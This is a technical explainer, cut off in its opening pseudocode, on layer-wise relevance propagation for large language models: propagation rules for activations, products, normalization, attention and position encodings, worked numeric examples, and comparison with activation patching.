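# Layer-wise relevance propagation for large language models: finding influential components, reading concepts in the residual stream and steering with them

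## What relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains one output of a neural network. It takes a single number from the output, such as the score for one possible next word, and works backward to the input, dividing that number among the parts of the network that produced it. Each part's share is called its relevance, which is positive if the part raised the score and negative if it lowered it. LRP began in 2015 as a way to show which pixels an image classifier relied on. In a large language model, it assigns relevance to words of the prompt, attention heads and individual neurons. Researchers hope to learn which parts matter for a given output, and perhaps to change the output by changing those parts.

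### The parts of a decoder-only transformer

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) defines such a model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a vector of logits. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A logit is the raw score for one possible next token, and the vector holds one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. After the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model gives "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris".

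The model looks up a vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both take the residual stream as input and add their output to it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. LRP is hard to apply to transformers partly because this step multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the prompt.

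The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as GELU to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the MLP neurons. According to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), an active neuron adds its own row of the second matrix to the residual stream. Training fixes the row, and the neuron's activation scales it.

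Normalization (LayerNorm or RMSNorm) rescales the vector to a standard size, usually just before each block. After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream again and multiplies it by a final matrix to get the logits.

### Splitting one score, layer by layer

LRP starts after an ordinary forward pass. The user picks one logit, often that of the predicted token, and sets its relevance to the logit's value and the relevance of every other logit to zero. The method then divides this relevance among the inputs of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, divides each share among the inputs of the layer below in the same way, and continues down to the token vectors.

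For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2, the inputs contribute 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × (−2) = −2, and the neuron's value is 4. If its relevance is also 4, the first input receives 6/4 of that relevance, which is 6, and the second receives −2/4, which is −2. The two shares add up to the neuron's relevance of 4.

For a whole linear layer, write $a_i$ for the activation of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ for its weight into neuron $j$, $b_j$ for a constant bias, and $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ for the total at neuron $j$. The ε-rule is

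$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

The sum over $j$ is there because one input usually feeds many neurons and collects a share from each. The rule comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced the method. Its central requirement is conservation, meaning that relevance has the same total at every layer:

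$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the chosen score and the superscript counts layers.

The small constant ε guards against division by nearly zero. If the second weight in the example were −5.9, the contributions 6 and −5.9 would almost cancel, leaving 0.1. A relevance of 1 would then split into 60 and −59. With ε at 0.1, the shares shrink to 30 and −29.5 and sum to 0.5, because ε absorbs the other half. In practice, ε is far smaller relative to the total and absorbs very little. Biases also receive relevance. In the original example, a bias of 1 raises the neuron's value to 5, and a relevance of 5 splits into 6 and −2 for the inputs and 1 for the bias. For these reasons, Samek, Arras and colleagues treat conservation as approximate in practice in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

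A second layer shows how the shares combine. The inputs are still $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and they now feed two hidden neurons, $h_1$ with weights 3 and −2 and $h_2$ with weights 1 and 1. Both neurons apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so their values are 4 and 3. The output multiplies $h_1$ by 2 and $h_2$ by −1 and adds the results, which gives 8 − 3 = 5.

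| Relevance arriving from | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ (relevance 8) | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| $h_2$ (relevance −3) | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 10 | −5 | 5 |

Negative relevance marks evidence against the chosen output, and it can be important evidence. For example, $h_2$ has relevance −3 because it lowers the score by 3. Signs multiply as relevance propagates backward. Both inputs excite $h_2$, but they receive negative relevance from it because $h_2$ lowers the score. An input that suppressed $h_2$ would receive positive relevance from it. Relevance values are not percentages, since $x_1$ receives 10 out of a total of 5.

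Conservation alone does not determine how to split a score. In the one-neuron example, splits of 2 and 2 or 4 and 0 would conserve the total just as well as 6 and −2. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and gave a conserving rule whose results are implausible because every input's relevance takes the sign of the prediction. A run whose relevances add up to the logit may therefore still assign relevance to the wrong parts.

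### Activation times a modified gradient

The ε-rule has another form, and most software relies on it. The factor $a_i$ appears in every term of the sum, so it can come out in front:

$$R_i = a_i\,\rho_i .$$

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call $\rho_i$ the propagation coefficient. An activation function $f$ has one input and one output, so LRP passes relevance through it unchanged. Substituting $R_j = a_j\rho_j$ and $a_j = f(z_j)$ into the rule, and leaving out ε, gives the left-hand formula below. On the right is the ordinary chain rule for the gradient of an output $y$:

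$$\rho_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,\rho_j , \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, f'(z_j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} .$$

LRP differs from the gradient only in using the ratio of output to input, $f(z)/z$, instead of the slope, $f'(z)$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) proves this for networks without multiplicative units. A programmer can therefore override the gradient of a few operations and use standard backpropagation to get a coefficient for every component in a single backward pass. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) generalizes the idea by assigning a modified gradient to every edge of the network's computation graph.

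For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are equal wherever the neuron is active, so in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input, as Ancona and colleagues also showed. In the worked example, the gradients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 5 and −5, and multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives the relevances 10 and −5. For GELU, the slope and ratio can differ even in sign. At $z = -1$, the slope is about −0.08 and the ratio about +0.16. In a transformer, attention and normalization add further differences, and most later work on LRP concerns those parts.

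The product form also helps to keep relevance apart from three quantities that people often read in its place.

Activation size is only one factor of the product, so a neuron can be strongly active without affecting the score in question. If the output in the example ignored $h_1$, the neuron's activation would still be 4, but its relevance would be 0. Relevance also depends on which logit the user asks about, while activation does not. A neuron whose activation is exactly zero gets zero relevance, even if the output depends on its staying at zero.

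An attention weight measures how much of one position's value vector a head mixes into another position. It doesn't reflect what that vector contains or what later layers do with it. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a Chinese–English translation model that dropped the word "zhong" (glossed in the paper as "house") and ended the sentence early. The attention weights were correctly high for "zhong", which was important for the next target word. Relevance was higher for the end-of-sentence token, which fits the error better. This is one hand-picked sentence, but it shows that the two measures can disagree.

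The plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the component changed slightly. Ancona and colleagues use a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 whatever the amounts. Someone who put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second got 10,500 from the first and 1,000 from the second. Gradient times input gives these contributions, while the gradient shows which investment would return more on additional money.

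### Activation patching, the direct measurement

Relevance is a calculation about a run that has already happened. To find out whether a component really influences the output, one has to change it and run the model again. Activation patching does this by replacing a component's activation with its value from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

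1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component, say the MLP output of one layer, with the saved value.
3. Compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the unpatched Colosseum run.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

A shift toward "Paris" means that the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. *PatchLens* (2026) counts three forward passes for a single test of this kind: one for each prompt and one with the patch. In the notation of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, the causal contribution of a component $n$ is

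$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{original}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{patch}})))) - \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{original}}))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of its output such as the difference between two logits, "do" stands for the overwriting, and the average runs over many prompt pairs.

Patching every component separately takes a lot of compute. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,024 patched runs per prompt pair for its heads alone, and it has far more MLP neurons than heads. LRP scores all of these components in one backward pass, so researchers looking for influential components use it to estimate what patching would have measured with less compute. Relevance patching (RelP) adapts LRP to pairs of prompts for this purpose.

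The two-layer example shows how such an estimate can succeed or fail under ablation, a cruder variant of patching that sets activations to zero. Setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output from 5 to 10, as its relevance of −5 implies. Setting $x_1$ to 0 should lower the output from 5 to −5, given its relevance of 10, but the actual output is −1 because $h_1$ drops below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero. Relevance describes the network in its original state, so the estimate can fail when a change is large enough to alter that state.

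Patching results also need careful interpretation. Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. When Heimersheim and Nanda swap Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country, for example, patching can find parts that distinguish the two people, but not parts that handle political leaders in general. The result also depends on the direction of copying. If a component works only when A and B both supply the right signal, copying A from a working run into a failing one changes nothing, since B is still wrong, while copying A from the failing run into the working one breaks the behavior. If either signal is enough, the results reverse. Models also contain backup heads that become active when another head fails. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disrupted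 part looked much less important than it was. Patching gives more direct evidence than LRP, but a disagreement between the two does not always mean that LRP is wrong.

### From image classifiers to language models

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on image classifiers and chose their rules largely by judgment. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) provided a theoretical basis in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, which later papers usually cite by its 2017 journal date. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a sum with one term per input, and those terms can serve as relevances. A good reference point is hard to find for an entire deep network, so deep Taylor decomposition makes one small expansion per neuron. The results closely resemble Bach and colleagues' rules. Choosing a propagation rule then means choosing reference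 points, which the method leaves to the user.

Ding and colleagues applied LRP to attention in a recurrent translation network in 2017. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, extended it to the transformer and measured how much of each prediction came from the source sentence and how much from the translation so far. The source's share fell as the translation grew. It dropped sharply when they replaced the start of the translation with random text, even a single token. They counted only positive contributions because heatmaps that included negative ones looked unreasonable to them.

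In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues showed that multiplying gradient by input breaks conservation in attention heads and LayerNorm. They fixed this by treating parts of both as constants, but then no relevance reached the queries and keys. AttnLRP, a set of rules published by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, propagates relevance through the softmax and through products of activations, so it can also score components inside the attention block. *CRANE* (2026) builds on AttnLRP to score MLP neurons by their contribution to a multilingual model's output in a given language.

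To apply LRP to a large language model, the user first chooses a propagation rule for each kind of operation in the model. The user then runs the forward and backward passes within the available memory, ranks the components by relevance, and tests the ranking by patching or removing the top-ranked components. It makes sense to interpret what those components represent, and to intervene on them to try to change the model's output, only after this test.

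## Choosing a propagation rule for each part of a transformer

The ε-rule covers only linear layers. A transformer also applies activation functions, multiplies activations by one another, rescales whole vectors and turns attention scores into weights with a softmax. Any deep learning library can compute gradient times input for these operations, but it usually assigns the wrong total relevance to their inputs. Most replacement rules hold one part of the operation constant at its value from the forward pass, so that the rest becomes linear and the ε-rule applies.

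A replacement rule should conserve relevance and assign none to an activation of exactly zero. Suppose a rule assigns relevance 1 to a value of 0 that arose as 3 − 3. In the layer below, the ε-rule then divides by 0 + ε, so with ε at one millionth, the two contributions receive relevances of 3 million and −3 million. Achtibat and colleagues trace the instability of several older transformer rules to this problem. An operation that outputs 0 whenever its input is 0 avoids this problem, because its zero output has no relevance to pass on. The softmax is the hardest case because its output is nonzero even when its input is 0.

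### Activation functions

GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. SiLU, the activation in LLaMA models, multiplies $z$ by the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 1$, GELU outputs 0.84, but its slope times its input is 1.08.

LRP instead passes the relevance through unchanged, which is called the identity rule:

$$R_z = R_{f(z)} .$$

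To implement the identity rule, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat $\Phi(z)$ as a constant and differentiate only the $z$ in front of it. The backward pass then multiplies by $\Phi(z)$, which is the ratio of the activation's output to its input. The rule is safe at zero for GELU and SiLU because both map 0 to 0. It would be risky at zero for a sigmoid, which maps 0 to 0.5.

For the neuron at $z = 1$, the relevance of 0.84 equals the drop in the GELU output when $z$ is set to 0. The slope better predicts the effect of a tiny change in $z$. Removing a component is a large change, which favors the identity rule.

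Older results may not include this step. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that early implementations of LRP for transformers applied their rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLP activations. The first implementation for a complete transformer that they know of dates from 2023.

### Products of activations

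The gated MLP in LLaMA 2 and Mixtral applies SiLU to the output of one linear layer and multiplies the result by the output of another. Both factors depend on the prompt. If they are 3 and 2, their product is 6. The gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor, so gradient times input assigns 6 to each. The total is 12, twice the output, and the surplus can compound because every layer contains such a product.

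The half rule restores the total by giving each factor half of the product's relevance:

$$R_a = R_b = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{ab} .$$

Here each factor receives 3. The split is equal even though 3 is larger than 2, because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule from Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over every order of adding them. Starting from zero, whichever factor is added first adds nothing and the other adds 6, so each averages 3. With $N$ factors, each gets a share of $1/N$. The result depends on the zero baseline. If both factors start from 1 instead, the same calculation gives them 3 and 2.

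Attention multiplies matrices, which means summing many such products. The ε-rule divides the relevance among the terms of the sum, and the half rule then divides each term between its two factors. For an output $O = AV$, with attention weights $A$ and values $V$, the weights receive

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}} ,$$

where position $j$ attends to position $i$ and $p$ counts the entries of the vector. The values receive the same terms, summed over $j$ instead of $p$. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on values of 4 and −4 contribute 3 and −1, which makes an output of 2. If its relevance is also 2, the weights receive 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the values. Without the 2 in the denominator, the shares would add up to 4.

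Under the half rule, the relevance of each factor in a product can depend on the order of multiplication, a weakness that checking conservation does not reveal. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The factors receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if a program computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). The function and its gradients are the same in both cases, and setting any one factor to zero lowers the result by 24. Treating the expression as a single three-way product would give each factor 8, but the software would have to recognize the two multiplications as a single product.

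This dependence on how a function is written violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. You et al. also measured this violation in two small image classifiers that shared all their weights, used attention without a softmax and differed only in the order of their matrix products. The classifiers computed the same function, but their relevances correlated at 0.79.

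A standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents that regrouping, but similar choices remain. SiLU is a product of $z$ and a sigmoid of $z$. The identity rule sends all the relevance to $z$, whereas the half rule would send half of it into the sigmoid. Choosing rules therefore also means deciding what counts as one operation. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, define rules for 47 basic tensor operations instead of for whole layers. This lets them handle many architectures without model-specific code, but the result can then depend on how a programmer happened to write the model.

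### Normalization

RMSNorm divides every entry of a vector by the vector's root mean square, $g(x)$. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation. Doubling the input leaves the output of either one essentially unchanged, so the slope in the direction of the input is almost zero. Gradient times input measures exactly that slope. Ali and colleagues derive how much relevance survives a LayerNorm:

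$$\sum_i R_{x_i} = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R_{y_i} .$$

With a variance of 1 and the common setting $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance passes through the normalization layer. A first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input splits the output into a slope term and a constant, and the constant acts as a bias that absorbs nearly all the relevance.

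For example, an RMSNorm with input (3, 4) divides by the root mean square, 3.54, and outputs (0.85, 1.13). Suppose the first output entry has relevance 0.85 and the second has none. Gradient times input assigns 0.54 and −0.54 to the two inputs, so the total relevance collapses from 0.85 to zero.

Ali and colleagues treat the scale as a constant. Dividing by a constant is a linear operation on each entry separately, so relevance passes through unchanged and the inputs receive 0.85 and 0. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion around zero.

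The fix leaves out any influence that runs through the scale. In the example, the second input receives no relevance, but removing it would shrink the root mean square and raise the first output from 0.85 to 1.41. A component can therefore look irrelevant under this rule when it matters because it makes the vector larger and so weakens everything else in it.

In LayerNorm, subtracting the mean still needs a rule. The subtraction is linear, so Ali and colleagues use the ordinary rule for linear operations. If the input is (3, 1), the mean is 2 and the first centered entry is 1, so a relevance of 1 on that entry splits into 1.5 for the first input and −0.5 for the second, matching their contributions. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), which applies LRP to a weather model, instead treats the entire LayerNorm as an identity, so the first input would receive 1 and the second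 0. This is simpler, but it can give relevance to an entry that was zero before centering. The two methods agree for RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract a mean.

### Residual additions

Suppose one entry of the residual stream is 5 and a block adds −4, leaving 1. If the resulting entry has relevance 1, the ε-rule assigns 5 to the stream and −4 to the block. These shares correctly sum to 1, but each is larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided.

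These numbers are mostly sensible for ranking components. Removing the block raises the entry from 1 to 5, so −4 correctly describes its effect. The addition passes the same propagation coefficient to both branches, and each branch multiplies it by its own activation. Large shares therefore reflect large activations that cancel. They become a problem when someone sums absolute values or reads a large positive share without the negative one next to it.

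Work on image classifiers offers alternatives. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, consider an equal split, which gives 0.5 to each branch, and a split by absolute size:

$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\, R , \qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\, R .$$

Here $h_s$ is the value from the skip connection, which corresponds to the residual stream, and $h_m$ is the block's output. The example gives 5/9 and 4/9, or about 0.56 and 0.44. Otsuki and colleagues chose this version after preliminary experiments on ResNet-50, and Lee and Millan Arias use the same ratio for additions in general. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* splits the relevance equally. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes artifacts in image heatmaps when the two branches' contributions differ in magnitude, and rescales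 the contributions before adding them.

These splits keep the numbers small but lose the sign. The block lowered the entry by 4 and now receives +0.44, so its propagation coefficient is 0.44/(−4), or −0.11, whereas the gradient is +1. Below that point, every neuron that helped push the entry down is credited with raising the score. That may be tolerable in an image heatmap, but it is a poor basis for deciding which attention head to remove. The transformer rules listed by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues include no special rule for residual additions, so these additions keep the signed shares.

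### Attention weights and the softmax

A token affects an attention head's output by supplying a value vector and by influencing how much weight the head places on each position. The two main rule sets for transformers differ in whether they propagate relevance through those weights.

If an attention head scores two positions 2 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With scalar values of 4 and 1, the head outputs 3.64. Gradient times input assigns 3.64 to the values and 0.63 each to the query and the keys, for a total of 4.90, which is 1.26 more than the output. Ali and colleagues show that this surplus is twice the covariance between scores and values, multiplied by the gradient at the head's output. The surplus is large when a head puts its weight on positions whose values stand out, so gradient times input can exaggerate the contributions of some heads and understate those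 of others.

#### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed numbers, so the head becomes a linear layer and the values receive the full relevance of 3.64. Arras and colleagues note that researchers had already used this "signal-take-all" rule for products in recurrent networks. The rule conserves relevance and needs no formula for the softmax.

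However, this rule set assigns no relevance to queries and keys. An early head that affects the output only by making a later head attend to the right word therefore receives no relevance. This matters less for a heatmap over the prompt than for a search for components, where the researcher may be looking for such a head.

#### Propagating through the softmax

AttnLRP first uses the half rule to divide the head's relevance between weights and values. It then takes the weights' share back to the scores with the rule

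$$R_{x_i} = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big) ,$$

where $x_i$ is a score, $s_i$ is the attention weight that the softmax computes from it, and $R'_i$ is the relevance arriving at that weight. A final application of the half rule divides each score's relevance between the query and the key.

With scores (2, 0) and incoming relevance (1, 0), the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second receives 0. A bias absorbs the remaining 0.76. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because part of the softmax's output does not come from the scores. Even when every score is zero, each of the $N$ positions gets a weight of $1/N$. Arras and colleagues note that the rule is the same as gradient times input applied to the softmax alone.

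Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance makes the relevances numerically unstable. Achtibat and colleagues tested two ways of doing so on LLaMA 2-7B, the identity rule and spreading the bias evenly over the scores, with a question about how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest in 1922. Both methods can assign relevance to scores at or near zero, and the next division then makes that relevance extremely large. The relevances reached magnitudes of about $10^{15}$ and looked like random noise. With constant attention or AttnLRP, they stayed between −4 and 4.

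Here is how the rules treat the two-position head, whose output and relevance are both 3.64:

| Rule | Values receive | Queries and keys receive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.64 | 1.26 | 4.90 |
| Constant attention | 3.64 | 0 | 3.64 |
| AttnLRP | 1.82 | 0.31 | 2.14 |

AttnLRP loses about 41% of the relevance in this head. The share lost depends on the scores and values, so it can vary widely between heads, and this distorts comparisons between components on either side of a softmax.

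#### What happens when all scores shift

A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. Adding 1 to both scores turns (2, 0) into (3, 1) but leaves the weights at 0.88 and 0.12 and the gradients unchanged. The relevance shares do change, because AttnLRP multiplies by the scores themselves. With the same incoming relevance (1, 0), the shares become 3 × 0.12, or about 0.36, and 1 × (0 − 0.12), or about −0.12. Adding 10 instead of 1 gives 1.43 and −1.19.

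The second position thus goes from neutral to harmful even though the head behaves identically. This is another failure of implementation invariance, and one can build it into a real model. In a transformer without rotary position encoding, adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores equally, which changes the relevance of the keys but not the output.

The total is 0.24 in all three cases because the terms in brackets always sum to zero across positions. A shift only moves relevance between positions, so the total a query receives is more trustworthy than the shares of individual keys.

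Any method that multiplies a gradient by an activation has some version of this problem. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) adds a constant to a network's input and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel it. The predictions and gradients stay the same, but gradient times input changes because the input does. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes a similar change at the output of an image classifier, adding the same amount to every class score. That amount depends on activations in one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities stay the same, but explanations that start from a raw score change. LRP users can avoid this problem at the output by explaining the difference between two logits, because any amount added to both cancels.

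#### Confident heads and flat heads

The softmax rule also assigns little relevance to the attention scores when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. With scores (10, 0) and incoming relevance (1, 0), the first score receives about 0.0005, because the softmax is almost flat there and a small change in the score would have almost no effect. A large change could still redirect the head's attention completely. The values still receive their half of the relevance, so the head appears in the results, but its queries and keys nearly disappear. The softmax that produces the final output probabilities has no values to receive the other half. To explain one of these probabilities, Achtibat and colleagues suggest raising the softmax temperature, which means dividing the scores by a larger number.

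You et al. describe a related failure when attention is flat. If several scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly equal and the local slope is not very informative, although removing one of the tokens could have a large effect. They compared LRP scores with the effect of deleting single tokens from the input of BERT, an older language model. Constant attention matched those effects better than AttnLRP on one dataset and about equally well on another. The gain came mostly from the middle and later layers. AttnLRP did better in Achtibat et al.'s own perturbation tests, which used larger models.

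Both rule sets remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) classifies transformer methods by this choice and lists a 2026 method for image transformers among those that hold attention fixed. Relevance patching also holds it fixed. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that process images together with text. Only AttnLRP can explain where a head attends and why. For studying what information a head passes on, holding attention constant gives a cleaner total and is unaffected by shifts in the scores.

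The MLP layers of mixture-of-experts models contain several alternative networks, called experts, and a softmax computes how much weight each selected expert gets. As with attention weights, the user can hold these routing weights constant or propagate relevance through them.

### Damping cancellation with the γ-rule

Linear layers can suffer from cancellation too. The γ-rule reduces it by boosting the contributions that agree with the sign of the neuron's total. For a neuron with a positive total $z_j$ and contributions $z_{ij}$, it is

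$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\, R_j ,$$

where $z^{+}$ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with a negative total boosts its negative contributions instead.

In the earlier one-neuron example, the ε-rule split a relevance of 4 into 6 and −2. Under the γ-rule with $\gamma = 1$, the shares are 4.8 and −0.8. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, they approach 4 and 0, the shares given by the z⁺-rule. The effect is larger when contributions nearly cancel. For contributions of 6 and −5.9, a relevance of 1 splits into 60 and −59 under the ε-rule but into 1.97 and −0.97 under the γ-rule with $\gamma = 1$.

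Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule for vision transformers and the ε-rule for language models. In deep vision models, gradients vary so erratically that heatmaps become noisy, and the γ-rule more than doubled the faithfulness score of the constant-attention method on one such model. They saw no noise in language models, where relevance was concentrated on a few tokens. They suspect that the discrete nature of text is part of the reason, but do not test this. The γ-rule also requires tuning $\gamma$ for each model and dataset.

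Leaving out the z⁺-rule is a sound default for language models. The rule plays down evidence against the output, but a search for influential components should find suppressing components as well as supporting ones. The rule can also mislead badly in extreme cases. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) builds an image classifier in which some regions of the input have no connection to the chosen output, then inserts a linear layer that leaves the function unchanged. With this layer, the z⁺-rule moves almost all the relevance to the disconnected regions, because the layer contains a neuron that collects positive contributions from them. Negative contributions cancel the neuron's effect on the output, but the z⁺-rule ignores them.

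### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself treats its input as an unordered set, so a transformer needs a way to encode word order. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier rule sets give this positional information no relevance of its own.

Older models add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. If one entry of the sum is 4, with 3 from the token and 1 from the position, the ε-rule splits a relevance of 4 into 3 and 1. If the user reports only the token's part, a quarter of the relevance is missing and the scores no longer add up to the logit. Bakish and colleagues measured this missing share in three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, and found that it was 17% of the total relevance in the smallest model, 22% in the middle one and 9% in the largest.

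LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma use rotary encoding instead. In every layer, they rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. Earlier rule sets treat the rotation as a fixed weight matrix, so all the relevance continues to the query and key. Nothing goes missing in this case, but the scores cannot show whether a word mattered for its meaning or for its place in the sentence. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as a factor in a product and assign it relevance by the half rule:

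$$R_{\mathrm{rotation}} = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\tilde{Q}} + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\tilde{K}} ,$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ and $\tilde{K}$ are the rotated query and key at that position. They collect this relevance separately in each layer, so that one layer's share does not hide another's.

A third scheme, ALiBi, adds a term to each attention score that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The ε-rule can then divide the score's relevance between content and distance. If content contributes 3 to the score and distance contributes −1, a relevance of 2 splits into 3 for content and −1 for distance.

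To show why this matters, Bakish and colleagues construct a tiny ALiBi model in which attention depends only on distance and every value vector is the same constant. The usual rules assign zero relevance to every token. This is correct for the tokens' content, which has no influence, but it omits the influence of position. In real models, both content and position matter. In Bakish and colleagues' tests on LLaMA 2-7B, positional relevance alone ranked tokens nearly as well as AttnLRP did, which suggests that it carries a real signal.

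The claim that relevance is conserved is weaker for rotary models than for models with added position vectors. The proof assumes that the underlying LRP rules conserve relevance, but the method builds on AttnLRP, whose softmax rule does not. Each token's final score also sums only the positive entries, so the scores shown to users do not add up to the logit. Positional relevance is most useful for explaining which tokens mattered, and it is not needed for ranking heads and neurons.

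### Checking the total and comparing the rules

After choosing the rules, the user should compare the sum of the input relevances with the starting score. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the model's biases to zero for this check, since biases otherwise absorb some relevance. Ali and colleagues left the biases in place and found small gaps, which they attributed to the biases. With constant attention and no biases, any gap beyond the effect of ε indicates a mistake in the code. With AttnLRP, a gap remains even in correct code, because the softmax has a built-in bias. It is therefore easier to get the sum right with constant attention before adding the softmax rule.

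| Layer | Rule | Held constant | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, SiLU | Identity | The factor that multiplies the input | Matches the effect of setting the input to zero |
| Gated MLP | Half | Nothing; each factor gets half | Prevents double counting |
| RMSNorm, LayerNorm | Identity for the scaling, ε-rule for the mean | The scale | Prevents the collapse of relevance |
| Residual addition | ε-rule | Nothing | Signed shares match the effect of removing a branch |
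| Residual addition | Split by absolute size | Nothing | Keeps shares small when branches cancel |
| Attention | Constant attention | The attention weights | Conserves relevance and is unaffected by score shifts |
| Attention | AttnLRP | Nothing | Gives relevance to queries and keys |
| Linear layers | ε-rule | The weights | Keeps opposing evidence and needs no tuning |
| Linear layers | γ-rule | The weights | Reduces noise in vision models |
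| Position encoding | ε-rule or half rule | Nothing | Separates a token's position from its content |

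## Running the method on a very large model

Even on a model with billions of parameters, a programmer can run LRP by rewriting a few operations in the forward pass. Ordinary backpropagation then computes the propagation coefficients, so the backward pass doesn't have to be written by hand. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as a few runs of the model. On large models, memory tends to be a tighter limit than time.

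### Turning backpropagation into LRP

PyTorch and similar libraries record the operations of the forward pass, then apply the chain rule to that record in reverse. A programmer can mark any value as a constant, which PyTorch calls detaching it. The forward pass still uses the value, but no gradient flows through it. Arras and colleagues prove that gradient times input, with suitable values detached, reproduces the rules for both constant attention and AttnLRP. Here are an RMSNorm and a gated MLP in pseudocode, with `constant` as the detaching function:

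```
def rms_norm(x):
    scale = sqrt(mean(x * x) + eps)
    return gain * x / constant(scale)

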